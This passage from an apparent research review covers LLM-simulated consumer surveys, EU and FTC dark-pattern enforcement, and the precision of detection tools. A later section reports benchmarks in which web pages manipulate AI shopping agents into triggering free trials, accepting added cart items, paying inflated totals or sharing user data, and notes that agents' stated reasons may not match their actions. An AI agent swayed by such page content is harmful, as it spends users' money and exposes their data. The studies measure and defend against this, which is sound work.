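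Their preferred solution is to tell the model about the experiment, including the range of prices and the fact that each customer sees only one, chosen at random. This made every model they tested more accurate, by between 1% and over 60%. The new instructions also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting customers' behavior, which may account for some of the gain.

Arbel instead hides the design from the model, because a model told what the researcher is comparing may give the answer the researcher seems to want. Both concerns are reasonable, and only a comparison with human answers can show which matters more for a given task. If Gui and Toubia's approach works better for advertising, the model would be forecasting survey results, much as an experienced market researcher does, rather than simulating a consumer.

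### Too little disagreement

Simulated people disagree less than real ones. Most of Patel and colleagues' models expected landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Most models also gave the same price when asked what a city can reasonably charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park, while a typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median.

Giving models personas is an unreliable way to restore the variety. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating several pieces of evidence were on a ten-point scale. They then gave three models the participants' demographic profiles and asked for ratings. All three did worse than guessing the average rating for everyone, which would have been wrong by 2.03 points on average. GPT-4.1 was wrong by 2.52, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. Some of the models did worse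 when they simulated people with low incomes, less education or a minority background.

Patel and colleagues found a similar but small bias. Across their 25 questions, the models' answers were closer to those of people who were white, male, over 44 or college-educated than to those of everyone else. Averaging over more sessions does not correct this kind of bias.

Two approaches are promising. Researchers can ask a model to estimate how many people would hold each view, instead of having it answer many times to reproduce the variety. They can also train a model on real answers, which improved accuracy for both Harrington and Stillwell's jurors and Gui and Toubia's shoppers.

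### Studies the models may have read

The models may have already learned the results of Arbel's three experiments. Jaeger's article, whose appendix contains the full text of the cases, came out in 2021, and the other two articles came out in 2020. Arbel acknowledges this risk but thinks random assignment reduces it, since no session has access to another session's answers. Random assignment does not solve the problem, because a model that has learned from Jaeger's article that people punish unusual carelessness can apply the lesson in every session.

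The models were probably not repeating the published ratings from their training data, because their own ratings differ so much from them. But Arbel counts a model as successful if it predicts the direction of an effect correctly, and retaining the gist of an article's conclusion would be enough for that. Gui and Toubia cite more encouraging evidence from 70 US studies, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (0.85) but were usually too large. In another set of 11 experiments, models reproduced only about half of the average effects.

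### The part no survey settles

Even a perfect simulation of consumers would leave open the normative question of what counts as reasonable. If a survey found that 12% of shoppers expect pastry labeled "Danish" to come from Denmark, the FTC would still have to decide whether those shoppers were reasonable. EU authorities have to make a similar judgment about what a reasonably observant person would notice.

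Arbel agrees that judges may depart from what people think, and sees honesty as the benefit of simulating consumers. A judge who knows that many people misread a claim can still rule for the seller, but can no longer say that nobody would misread it. Arbel would require courts to disclose the model and the prompt, and let both sides challenge them. This seems sensible, but it depends on the simulation being accurate. Otherwise the judge would replace an untested intuition with a number that is also untested but may look more authoritative.

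### Hard cases

A practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of buyers. If a quarter of real buyers think the supplement trial ends by itself, a model that always gives the most common answer will put the share misled at zero. Gui and Toubia's best model captured some variation, but perhaps not enough. Even after training on survey data, and with the experiment explained, its predicted share of buyers was off by an average of 11 percentage points. An error of that size could hide the 10% or 15% that mattered in the Firestone case. Some of the error might cancel out when researchers subtract the control group's result, but they would have to check.

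**Vulnerable groups.** If the seller targets people with chronic insomnia, the simulated consumers should have that condition too, but adding "you have insomnia" to a prompt may produce only a stereotype. Arbel warns that simulation becomes less reliable as the group narrows. The errors may also be worst for groups the law gives extra protection. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more susceptible to mild dark patterns, and Harrington and Stillwell found that some models had particular trouble simulating less educated people. For such groups, a small survey of real people is probably better evidence than a large simulated one.

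**Advertisements for one viewer.** An advertising system could infer from someone's late-night searches that they cannot sleep, and write a version of the supplement page for that person alone. If the target group is one person, asking how an ordinary member would respond no longer separates reasonable misunderstandings from odd ones. It would be better to define the group by the trait the system acted on, here searching for sleep remedies at night.

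Surveys are also difficult when every viewer sees a different version. Simulated readers may be most useful here, because they could go through thousands of versions and pick out the few worth showing to real people. They could not establish what a particular viewer understood, since general models struggle to imitate individuals. The seller's own records, such as which versions produced the most sign-ups among people with a given trait, would be stronger evidence because they describe real customers.

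Under the unfairness test, whether consumers could reasonably avoid an injury depends on what they do as well as how they read. Simulated shoppers who read everything and never forget a deadline will make the injury look easy to avoid.

Models may also differ from people in judging what a consumer could reasonably have done. In Arbel's negligence experiment, the models blamed defendants much more than people did for skipping a cheap precaution. If they judge consumers the same way, they will blame a customer who didn't cancel when it took one easy click. Jaeger's participants would probably look instead at how many other customers had canceled in time.

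### What a validation would look like

A convincing test for deception would ask models and newly surveyed people the same funnel questions about advertisements that were not in the models' training data, then compare their answers. Researchers could write new advertisements or collect ones published after training ended. They would make a control version of each and fix the prompts and scoring before seeing any human answers. Some advertisements should be honest and some should be close cases, since Kocyigit and colleagues' dark pattern detector did worst where experts disagreed.

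The model should predict how much larger the share of people misled is in the main group than in the control group. The human estimate of that difference also has to be precise. If 35% of the main group and 20% of the control group misunderstand, with 200 people in each, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is almost nine points either way. With 800 people in each group, it falls to about four. Each participant could judge several unrelated advertisements to keep the cost down.

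The researchers should report errors separately for groups such as older people and people with less education. They should also check whether the models predicted the less common misreadings as well as the most common one. If they train a model on some of the surveys, they should test it on kinds of product that were not in the training data, as Gui and Toubia did when they trained on three groups of groceries and tested on the fourth.

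The models also need to be compared with other ways of estimating how many people an advertisement misleads. One is to guess the average rate of deception for every advertisement, which did better than any of the three models in Harrington and Stillwell's study. Another is to have an experienced FTC lawyer read the advertisement and make an estimate. A model that predicts the survey results no better than the lawyer could still help review large numbers of advertisements, but it would give a judge no better reason than the lawyer's estimate to believe that consumers were misled.

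## From a flag to a legal finding

A flag on the supplement page gives an agency a place to look. Before it can fine the seller, the agency has to establish what the seller did, match that conduct to a legal provision, and be ready to defend both conclusions in court. Rossi and Parkin mapped this work from interviews with nine EU practitioners in early 2025. Six worked at consumer or data protection agencies, and the other three at a business, a policy-making organization and a non-governmental organization. All nine had direct experience detecting dark patterns, so a typical official may know less about the tools.

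### The seven steps

The map has seven steps, though not every organization takes all of them. The supplement seller's case could go like this:

1. Prevention. The agency publishes guidance on the law or offers a self-assessment tool. A seller who uses it may take the clock down before there is a case.
2. Collection. Staff or scraping programs copy pages from many sites, sometimes thousands. They may have to disguise where they are browsing from, because some businesses block visitors from government networks.
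3. Screening. The agency picks a few suspects. Software can raise flags, but complaints, press coverage, company size and the agency's priorities also influence the choice.
4. Gathering facts. The agency finds out who runs the site and asks for information that the page does not contain. Software may suggest an owner, but one practitioner said that the agency still needs a certified document from the website registry.
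5. Legal assessment. A person decides whether the facts fit a provision, often by comparing them with earlier judgments. One consumer agency has software that looks for contract terms similar to those in past rulings. An official there also mentioned consumer surveys and tests of bodily reactions, such as stress, as evidence that an interface manipulates people.
6. Action. Smaller businesses often get a letter and a chance to change the page, since some do not realize that a plugin from another company breaks the law. Software can draft the letters. Severe cases may go straight to a fine.
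7. Checking. Some agencies return to see whether the seller kept its promise. One practitioner warned that a company may restore the old design a year later.

Software helps most with collecting pages, screening them and recording what was on them. It can also repeat the final check with little effort, because by then the agency knows what to look for.

Some checks require human participants. The European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024) reports that a contractor ran six experiments from late 2022 to test whether companies' promised changes informed consumers. The participants were real consumers with incentives to shop as they normally would. A simulated survey can only estimate this kind of evidence, but the agencies collected it after the companies had agreed to change, not to prove a violation.

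### Facts that no page can show

The supplement case depends on four facts that are missing from the page.

| Fact | What the page shows | How an agency can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Real stock | "Only 3 left" | Written request for stock records, or an inspection |
| Past prices | A crossed-out $120 | Dated copies of the page from before the sale, or the seller's price records |
| The trial behind the health claim | "Clinically shown to improve sleep" | Demand that the seller produce it, then ask an expert |
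| Whether the timer resets | A ten-minute countdown | Recording the page past zero, or reading its code |

Reading a page's code can sometimes expose an invented stock number, as it did for Mathur and colleagues, but not if the number comes from the seller's server. The practitioners Rossi and Parkin describe then have to get the information from the company, and can send written requests, question people, or carry out a "dawn raid", an unannounced inspection of the premises. The agency needs the records for the day it copied the page, because a full warehouse in June does not prove that a low-stock label was false in March.

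To check past prices itself, the agency has to start recording them before the sale. ICPEN's *Consumer Protection* describes how 13 national authorities tracked the prices of 16,000 products on 176 websites for a month to check discounts on Black Friday 2022. Under the EU's 30-day rule, one dated copy of the supplement page from 25 days before the sale, showing $59.95, would be enough to prove that the $120 is wrong. Clearing an honest seller takes more evidence, because a lower price on any unrecorded day would mean the seller had broken the rule. An agency that discovered the page during the sale would have to ask the seller for its price records.

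The health claim depends on a study that may not exist. Article 12 of the UCPD lets the agency demand proof from the seller, so it does not have to run its own trial. If the seller produces a study, an expert has to judge whether it tested this supplement, at this dose, on people like the buyers.

The timer is the only one of the four facts an agency can usually establish without the seller's cooperation. Three of the practitioners described time-stamped captures of web pages, including continuous recordings of countdowns. Repeat visits also work when the server controls the clock and the page's code contains no evidence about it.

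Some practitioners expected that businesses trying to avoid scrutiny would move more of their deception onto their own servers. If that happens, page scans will detect less of it, and agencies will need more requests and inspections, which take far more staff time.

### Why a person still decides

None of the nine practitioners believed that a legal process could rely on automated tools alone. A specialist at a data protection agency told Rossi and Parkin that "the one who makes the decision is always the human". The practitioners' reasons concerned the law, the evidence and the number of cases they can handle.

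Most tools sort designs into categories that do not match legal provisions. The practitioner from a business wanted a "black and white answer" on whether a particular screen breaks a particular article. Rossi and Parkin examined nine academic tools and found that only four were designed to look for violations. All four deal with cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. The law on these banners is unusually specific. The Court of Justice has ruled, for example, that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. The other five tools are the crawl by Mathur and colleagues, AidUI, UIGuard, DPGuard and DeceptiLens, which Rossi helped develop.

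Each flag would need more than the name of a law to solve this. A useful flag on the supplement page's clock would cite entry 7 of the EU blacklist, attach a recording of the page, and list what is still unproved, in this case whether the offer continues after the clock reaches zero. An official could then see how much work the next step would take.

The practitioners' second concern was evidence. A business that appeals will look for weaknesses in how the agency collected its data, so the agency needs a "chain of proof" from the first copy of the page to the decision. Rossi and Parkin found that most academic crawlers do not record the time of each capture. Details such as the choice of browser can matter, because another expert may have to reproduce the result.

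Language models make it harder to turn a flag into a legal finding. Practitioners did not know whether courts would admit a model's output, and the rules of evidence differ between EU countries. One practitioner reported that a tool had wrongly flagged information as missing. Others worried about sending confidential case files to an outside company's model or using the files to train a model.

Some of these objections apply only if the agency uses the model's opinion as evidence. If a flag leads an official to open the supplement page and record it, the case file can include the official's recording without the flag. Such a tool mainly has to make good recordings itself, because the seller may change the page before the official arrives. The agent that Sun and colleagues built comes close to this. It saved screenshots, page code and video of each visit so that a person could check every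 flag against them.

This does not remove the problem entirely, because the model still helped choose the target. In some countries an agency must be able to show that it selected businesses fairly. If nobody can explain why the model flagged one supplement seller but not its competitor, the seller may complain that the agency singled it out.

The third constraint is staff. The European Commission reports that national authorities sent one another 283 cross-border requests for enforcement measures in 2022 and 2023. A single check of influencers in November 2023 flagged 358 people for further investigation. The figures are not strictly comparable, since authorities also pursue domestic cases, but they show how quickly screening can outpace enforcement. Better detection does little for an agency that already has more suspects than it can investigate, unless it also helps rank them.

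Authorities can save effort by dealing with companies that serve many sellers. In October 2022 Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, agreed to respond to authorities' requests to take down shops that break EU law, for example with fake scarcity claims. In January 2023 Mastercard, Visa and American Express agreed to change their rules and payment windows so that customers see when they are agreeing to recurring charges. Both agreements could help the supplement seller's customers without anyone building a case against the seller.

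Such agreements are quicker than litigation, but they are not legal findings. EU authorities opened a joint action over Amazon Prime in April 2021, and by July 2022 Amazon had agreed to let European customers cancel in two clicks. It settled the FTC's case more than three years later.

### A regulator who was pleasantly surprised

One lawyer at a consumer protection agency was less sceptical. The lawyer described testing a new tool based on a language model on websites that staff had already examined, and found it "quite surprising" that the model "found more [possible] dark patterns than humans". The staff disagreed with some of its flags but thought that many gave them further issues to consider.

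This is one person's recollection, and Rossi and Parkin give no counts. A tool that flags too much will find more than the staff did, and the data-broker agent flagged too much when Sun and colleagues told it to act as an auditor. But the recollection is plausible, because officials are not interface designers and may overlook tricks they have never seen. It suggests that agencies should not treat their own staff's list as complete when they test a tool. The lawyer still wanted staff training and caution about relying on the tool.

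The interviews predate the strongest current models, which might change some minds about reliability. Even a stronger model would lack the seller's stock records, and a court would still ask how the agency obtained its evidence.

### When violations are rare

The share of flags that are right, called precision, depends on both the tool and how common violations are. The best version of the agent that Sun and colleagues tested had 88% precision, 74% recall and 87% accuracy on data brokers' websites, where dark patterns were very common. The calculation below estimates the agent's precision if dark patterns were rare.

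1. The annotators marked 266 patterns. The agent raised 225 flags, of which 198 were right. It therefore missed 68 patterns and raised 27 false flags, making 95 errors.
2. An accuracy of 86.7% means that errors were 13.3% of all judgments. Dividing 95 by 0.133 gives about 714 judgments, each about one pattern on one site.
3. Positives were 266 of 714, or 37%. In the other 448 judgments there was no pattern to find.
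4. The false-alarm rate was 27 of 448, or 6%.
5. Now suppose that only 5% of 1,000 judgments are positive. There are 50 patterns to find, and the agent finds 74.4% of them, or about 37.
6. It also wrongly flags 6% of the other 950, or about 57.
7. Of its 94 flags, 37 are right, which is about 40%.

The agent is no worse in the second case. It has fewer patterns to find and more chances to raise a false alarm.

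The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The examples show how common some real practices are, but Sun and colleagues did not test their agent on any of the shopping practices.

| Share of cases that are positive | Example | Correct flags per 1,000 cases | False flags per 1,000 cases | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Shops with a practice classed as deceptive, 2019 crawl | 12 | 59 | 17% |
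| 5% | The calculation above | 37 | 57 | 39% |
| 10.5% | Shops with false timers, 2022 EU sweep | 78 | 54 | 59% |
| 30% | Traders with incorrect discounts, EU sweep published in 2026 | 223 | 42 | 84% |
| 37% | Data brokers | 277 | 38 | 88% |

The main assumption, which may not hold, is that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same as violations become rarer. Plain pages with nothing suspicious on them would probably cause fewer false alarms, while honest shops with real countdowns could cause more. The 6% false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only 27 false flags. Rates of 4% or 8.5% would fit the data reasonably well. If 5% of cases were violations, about 49% of flags would be correct at the lower rate and about 32% at the higher rate.

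Other assumptions favor the agent. The figures omit visits that it failed to complete, and Sun and colleagues drew its worked examples from the same sites. The calculation also assumes that every pattern the annotators marked is a true case, although a dark pattern may be lawful. If half of the marked patterns were lawful, only about one flag in five would identify a violation.

The agent checked each site for eight patterns, which adds to the problem. If its false alarms were independent, a site with none of the eight would still have about a 39% chance of at least one flag. The chance would be lower if false alarms tended to fall on the same sites.

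Whether 40% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. An agency that picked cases at random would examine 20 to find one real pattern. With the agent's flags it would examine two or three, but it would miss the 13 patterns that the agent did not flag. A platform that automatically suspended every flagged seller would be wrong in about six of every ten suspensions.

Reviewers also have to reject false flags, and the participants who tested UIGuard mostly failed to do so. An agency could test its reviewers by mixing pages it knows are not deceptive into the flagged pages it gives them.

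The arithmetic also supports the way agencies already work. Rossi and Parkin found that agencies run campaigns against a particular practice or sector, often after complaints, instead of trying to cover everything. In a sector where violations are common, a larger share of the flags is correct, even if the tool does not improve.

### Tools that authorities run

The most developed public example is the eLab, a set of investigation tools that the European Commission funds and runs for national consumer authorities. By the end of 2023 it had 200 users in 25 countries. They can use it to imitate a phone or tablet, collect evidence and investigate who is behind a website. Authorities can also use it for mystery shopping, in which an official poses as a customer (BEUC, 2024).

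The eLab includes AI tools that look for misleading discounts, fake reviews and missing contact details. The Commission has published results for the discount tool from the 2022 check of 16,000 products. More than half had an announced price cut for Black Friday, and 23% of those announcements, covering at least 1,800 products, were clearly inconsistent with EU law. At least 43% of the websites had a violation.

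In 2023, authorities in 16 countries used the tool on more than 28,000 products in over 500 shops, and more than 70% of the shops had at least one incorrect discount. The increase does not show that shops behaved worse, because the sample was different. A shop also counts as a violator if a single discount is wrong, so its chance of being counted depends on how many of its products the authorities follow.

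The Commission's account gives the number of breaches but no error rate. The tool's task is easier than a dark pattern detector's because Article 6a mostly requires comparing numbers. Incorrect discounts are also common, and both facts should keep the share of false flags low. The tool could still confuse two versions of a product or miss a national exception. Checking a sample of flags against the sellers' own price records would show how often this happens.

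Some discount cases have also reached a legal finding. Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC, 2026) says it has successfully prosecuted retailers including Boots, DID Electrical and Brown Thomas Arnotts since new rules on sales prices took effect. These cases are evidence that the rules can be enforced, but not that the AI tool works, because an inspector with dated price records could prove the same breach.

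The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports on authorities' latest joint check, which covered more practices and examined 314 traders during Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. Of these traders, 30% referred to discounts incorrectly and 18% used pressure selling, such as countdowns or claims of low stock. More than half of the pressure-selling cases were misleading. The report does not specify whether authorities used the AI tool or how they established that a claim of scarcity was fake, which is the harder question for the supplement page.

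Other tools gather consumer complaints instead of scanning sales pages. Poland's consumer authority developed software that lets consumer associations use AI to build a database of complaints. France's online platform, SignalConso, collects reports about individual traders. Complaints can reveal problems that a scan of the sales page would miss, such as charges after a customer has canceled.

The Commission can coordinate these investigations but cannot enforce the rules. Its November 2026 proposals would let it enforce them in large cases. Alongside the Digital Fairness Act, it proposed a new regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, which would set out the Commission's powers to investigate, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

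The supplement seller would probably be too small for the Commission to pursue. Under the current definition, an infringement has an EU dimension only if it affects consumers in at least two-thirds of member countries, together containing at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the seller were active only in Italy and Poland, those countries' authorities would still handle the case.

Those authorities might still benefit, because companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative there, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports. This could matter in cases like that of the ticket resale site Viagogo, whose location outside the EU helped complicate a joint action that EU authorities began in April 2021. The talks had only reached their final stage by the end of 2023, when Viagogo promised, among other things,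 to stop pressuring customers with excessive countdown messages.

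## Shopping agents that meet deceptive offers

An agent sent to buy a sleep aid only has to avoid starting the trial, but it may start it even if it can recognize dark patterns. The models in *DECEPTICON* spotted most of the patterns in a recognition test, but the patterns usually worked on agents carrying out the benchmark's tasks for a user.

### Two benchmarks that disagree

DECEPTICON, presented by Cuvin, Zhu and Yang of Stanford University at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30. Each includes a dark pattern that the agent can avoid while still completing the task. Language models wrote the websites for 600 tasks, and the other 100 use saved copies of real sites. A dark pattern counts as successful if the agent triggers it, for example by paying for a vase that the site added to the order, whether or not the agent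 also buys the bouquet.

On the generated sites, the patterns worked in 60% to 79% of attempts, depending on the agent. They worked in 31% of attempts by people, who did not know the study was about dark patterns. The paper's summary gives the agents' figure as over 70% on both kinds of site, but the average for the six agents is 71% on the generated sites and 66% on the real ones. With the patterns removed, every agent completed at least 98% of the tasks.

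*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that dark patterns worked on agents and people at almost the same rate. The study used a purpose-built browser extension to insert them into live pages, across 313 tasks on 55 real websites. Twenty-nine people did 10 to 20 tasks each, and 25 of them believed that the patterns came from the websites. Three of the models were also tested in DECEPTICON, so the results can be compared. The table gives the share of attempts in which the pattern worked.

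| | DECEPTICON, generated sites | DECEPTICON, real sites | SusBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 33.4% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 68.0% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 34.0% and 37.6% (two agents) |

The human results are nearly identical and the models are the same, so something else must explain the disagreement. The software around the model explains a little of it. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini in Browser Use, a program that lets a model control a browser, while Cuvin and colleagues ran them in a simpler program. The only DECEPTICON agent that used Browser Use, with OpenAI's o3 model, was the least susceptible, but the patterns still worked on it 60% of the time.

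The tasks probably matter more. In SusBench, the trick is often an extra offer unrelated to the task. An agent told to put a jacket in the shopping bag has no reason to choose "Start free trial" over "No, thanks", however many people the page says have joined. In DECEPTICON, the misleading information can bear on the agent's choice. One task was to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up warned that Air Fryer B would soon be gone forever. An agent without a clear definition of "best" may treat the pop-up as evidence. Claims about what other customers do worked on DECEPTICON's agents 60% to 94% of the time, and on people 18% of the time. In SusBench, such claims worked less than 10% of the time on both people and agents.

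The benchmarks also cover different patterns. DECEPTICON includes obstruction, such as a cancellation page full of hurdles. Obstruction worked in 86% to 100% of attempts on agents and 44% of attempts on people. SusBench has no such category and no countdowns. Cuvin and colleagues also had an agent try each generated task so that they could use the results to make the next version of the pattern harder. They ran this process only once to avoid fitting the patterns to the agent, and the saved real sites produced a similar gap, so the process is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

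The two studies agree most closely on items or options that a site adds or selects without asking. DECEPTICON's "sneaking" patterns worked on people in 55% of attempts and on agents in 50% to 86%. SusBench's pre-selected options worked on people in 56% of attempts and on agents in 63% to 87%. Trick wording, such as a double negative, also worked on people and agents about half the time.

Shoppers in SusBench failed most often on hidden information, in 82% of people's attempts and 85% to 92% of agents' attempts. An attempt counted as a failure if the shopper never clicked the text that concealed the information, such as an extra fee, even if the shopper would have paid the fee anyway. The score therefore measures a lack of investigation more than a bad purchase.

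Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and any agent on any pattern, but each comparison included only about 30 to 45 attempts by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for pre-selected options 87% of the time and people 56% of the time, yet even this gap was not significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. The overall human rate is more reliable, though the participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online.

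### Failing too early to be fooled

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and the patterns succeeded about 40% of the time with the smallest and 74% with the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer raised the rate from about 38% to 71%, but more reasoning made little difference for o3.

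The completion rates suggest a less alarming explanation, that weak agents look resistant because they get lost before reaching the point where the trick could work. The smallest Qwen model completed its task in 11.7% of attempts and triggered the pattern in at most 43.8%, so at least 44% of attempts did neither. The largest model completed its task in 38.6% of attempts.

For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built four websites (a shop, a news site, a streaming service and a health portal) with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. They ran six agents, using GPT-4o, three times on each of 88 combinations of a task and a single pattern. The patterns worked 41% of the time on average.

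| Agent | Fell for it, finished the task | Fell for it, failed the task | Avoided it, finished the task | Avoided it, failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 40.5% | 31.8% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Browser Use | 46.2% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 17.0% |
| DoBrowser | 29.5% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 37.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7% | 25.8% | 12.9% | 55.7% |
| WebArena | 5.0% | 9.9% | 17.9% | 67.2% |
| Agent-E | 8.3% | 3.8% | 21.6% | 66.3% |

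Skyvern fell for the patterns six times as often as Agent-E, but the two served users about equally poorly. Each of the six agents both finished the task and avoided the pattern in only 13% to 22% of runs. The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which the three weakest agents avoided the pattern but failed the task. In most of them, the agent got stuck or gave up before reaching the pattern, and only a minority showed deliberate avoidance.

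Even among the runs that finished the task, Browser Use fell for the pattern 77% of the time and Agent-E only 28%, so getting stuck does not fully explain the difference between them. Agent-E may have finished mainly the shorter tasks, where there was less to fall for, or it may have been more careful.

Several design patterns together can influence an agent more than any one of them alone. Skyvern rejected a pop-up with a shaming message when it was the only pattern on the page, but accepted it when the page had two other obstructions. The supplement page combines several suspect designs, so tests of single patterns may underestimate its effect on an agent.

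### Checking the cart

Shi, Fang and Chen tested some tricks that a shopper could catch by checking the bill (*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Association for Computational Linguistics meeting, July 2026). Their tool, WebDecept, alters a test shop while an agent is using it, for example by adding a donation to the cart or raising the total to 120% of the correct amount. They ran five models on 45 shopping tasks with seven deceptions.

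Each agent ran once with a brief warning that websites may not be trustworthy and once with detailed rules. The rules required the agent to check that the cart held only what the user wanted and that the total added up, and to stop if it did not. The table shows how often two of the models took the unsafe action in runs that reached the deception.

| Deception | GPT-5.1, warning | GPT-5.1, rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, rules |
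|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up offer | 0% | 0% | 62% | 41% |
| Pop-up written to suit the user's task | 2% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Item added to the cart | 100% | 11% | 100% | 27% |
| Total 20% too high | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Link that leads to the wrong place | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 ignored nearly every pop-up but paid the inflated total every time, even when instructed to check the sum. It objected more often when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount. It would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark made only of pop-ups.

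The rules worked well against added items, but GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of those tasks with the rules, compared with 53% with the warning, probably because it often stopped when it found the extra item. Most shoppers would prefer that to an unwanted donation, though they would still have to buy the product themselves. The inflated total is simpler to address, because ordinary software can add up the cart and compare the result with the amount due without a language model.

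Shi, Fang and Chen did not test people, so their results do not show whether agents check a bill less carefully than shoppers do.

### Newer models and truthful steering

The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer ones, up to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The study uses nine imitation marketplaces and shopping requests that each have a single best product. Each marketplace has a neutral version and a version that steers buyers with eight techniques, including sponsored placement, delayed costs and urgency messages. All the facts given are true, and an agent can find them before it pays.

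Across five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the steering version. The most robust agent in this main test, GPT-5.6 Sol with little reasoning, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

More reasoning helped here, unlike in DECEPTICON. In the general retail marketplace with steering, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. GPT-5 with little reasoning never bought it. Newer models may be better at resisting steering, but the two benchmarks also reward different behavior. Comparing dozens of products takes persistence, which longer reasoning can supply, whereas an agent can do well in DECEPTICON with hardly any reasoning by closing a pop-up and moving on.

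Extra reasoning did not help against steering in a much larger shop, with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. With a lot of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best product in 90% of attempts without steering and in none of 50 attempts with steering. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product. Few people would read 88 pages either, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison.

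Li and colleagues then added software that makes the agent write down the user's requirements before it starts and offers it a tool for checking its evidence before it pays. This raised the success rate in the large shop to 80%, while giving the same advice in the instructions raised it only to 13%.

These results concern bad purchases more than deception. A seller may lawfully pay for a better position if the page makes that clear, so an agent that buys a sponsored product has not necessarily encountered an illegal practice. Delayed costs are closer to deception, because the listed price is misleading even when the full price appears later. When delayed costs were the only technique used, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller version, bought the product with the delayed cost in 35 of 60 attempts.

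GPT-5.6 is itself no longer OpenAI's newest model, so the figures may already be out of date.

### Noticing a trick and avoiding it

An agent can avoid a trick without noticing it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (September 2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues scored avoidance and recognition separately. They ran six agents on 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. They recorded what each agent did and read its written reasons to see whether it had recognized the manipulation.

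No agent mentioned the manipulation on more than six of the 16 sites, and most did so on three or four. Yet all six agents avoided the patterns based on urgency, scarcity, shaming and the behavior of other customers. When GPT-4o resisted an emotional appeal, it explained that it was choosing the first item with a reasonable price. That habit protects a shopper from expensive extras, but on the supplement page it would lead the agent to accept the deceptive "free" trial.

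Agents also failed to protect users from problems they had noticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 noted that a box for sharing the user's information was already ticked, and left it ticked. Claude saw an extra copy of a product in the cart and went on to the checkout. In DECEPTICON, an agent called a double negative deceptive but misread it and agreed to share the user's data.

In DECEPTICON, Cuvin and colleagues tested two defenses against dark patterns. Adding definitions and examples of the patterns to the agents' instructions reduced the patterns' success rate by 12% on average. Having a second model inspect each page and point out the suspicious element reduced it by 28.6%. The average share of completed tasks rose from 23.4% with no defense to 42.6% with the instructions and 58.3% with the second model. Recognition therefore helped considerably, but many agents still went wrong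 after another model had shown them the trick. In a small test with two tasks, Ersoy and colleagues told agents exactly how to avoid a particular pattern, and the agents still fell for the patterns 43% of the time.

Most of the studies did not score noticing at all:

| Study | Date | Newest OpenAI model tested | Did the researchers measure noticing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | September 2025 | Operator | Yes, from the agents' written reasons |
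| DECEPTICON | ICLR 2026 | GPT-5 | In a separate recognition test, and by reading examples of agents' reasoning |
| SusBench | March 2026 | GPT-5 | Not for agents; interviews with the people |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 2026 | GPT-4o | No, but they reviewed recordings of 50 runs |
| Shi, Fang and Chen | July 2026 | GPT-5.1 | No score, but they read logs to explain failures |
| Li and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 | No, but they reviewed 200 runs to explain bad purchases |

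Written reasons are an imperfect measure of whether an agent recognized a trick, because it may take account of the trick without mentioning it. Operator, a shopping and browsing agent from OpenAI, gave its reasons only when the researchers asked after the task, so its explanation could have had little to do with its actions.

Having a person watch the agent is one way to limit the damage. In the second part of the study, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight, which they could stop. Supervision improved avoidance for ten of the 16 patterns, made no difference for four and reduced it for two. The paper counts 14 improvements, which seems to include the ties. Only about 11 people saw each pattern in each condition. Participants often avoided a trick by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, but they reported noticing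 fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked.

Operator and Claude's computer-use agent also sometimes stopped to ask the user before accepting terms or sharing data. Tang and colleagues counted this as avoiding the pattern. In Guo and colleagues' study, a program stood in for the user and automatically approved requests for permission from OpenAI's agent, so asking could not improve the agent's score.

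### Who is misled when an agent reads the offer

An offer that would mislead people is still unlawful when an agent reads it. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was deceived, so it could pursue the supplement seller even if every buyer so far had used an agent. Authorities in the EU could likewise pursue a seller for using a false deadline, which is on the EU blacklist.

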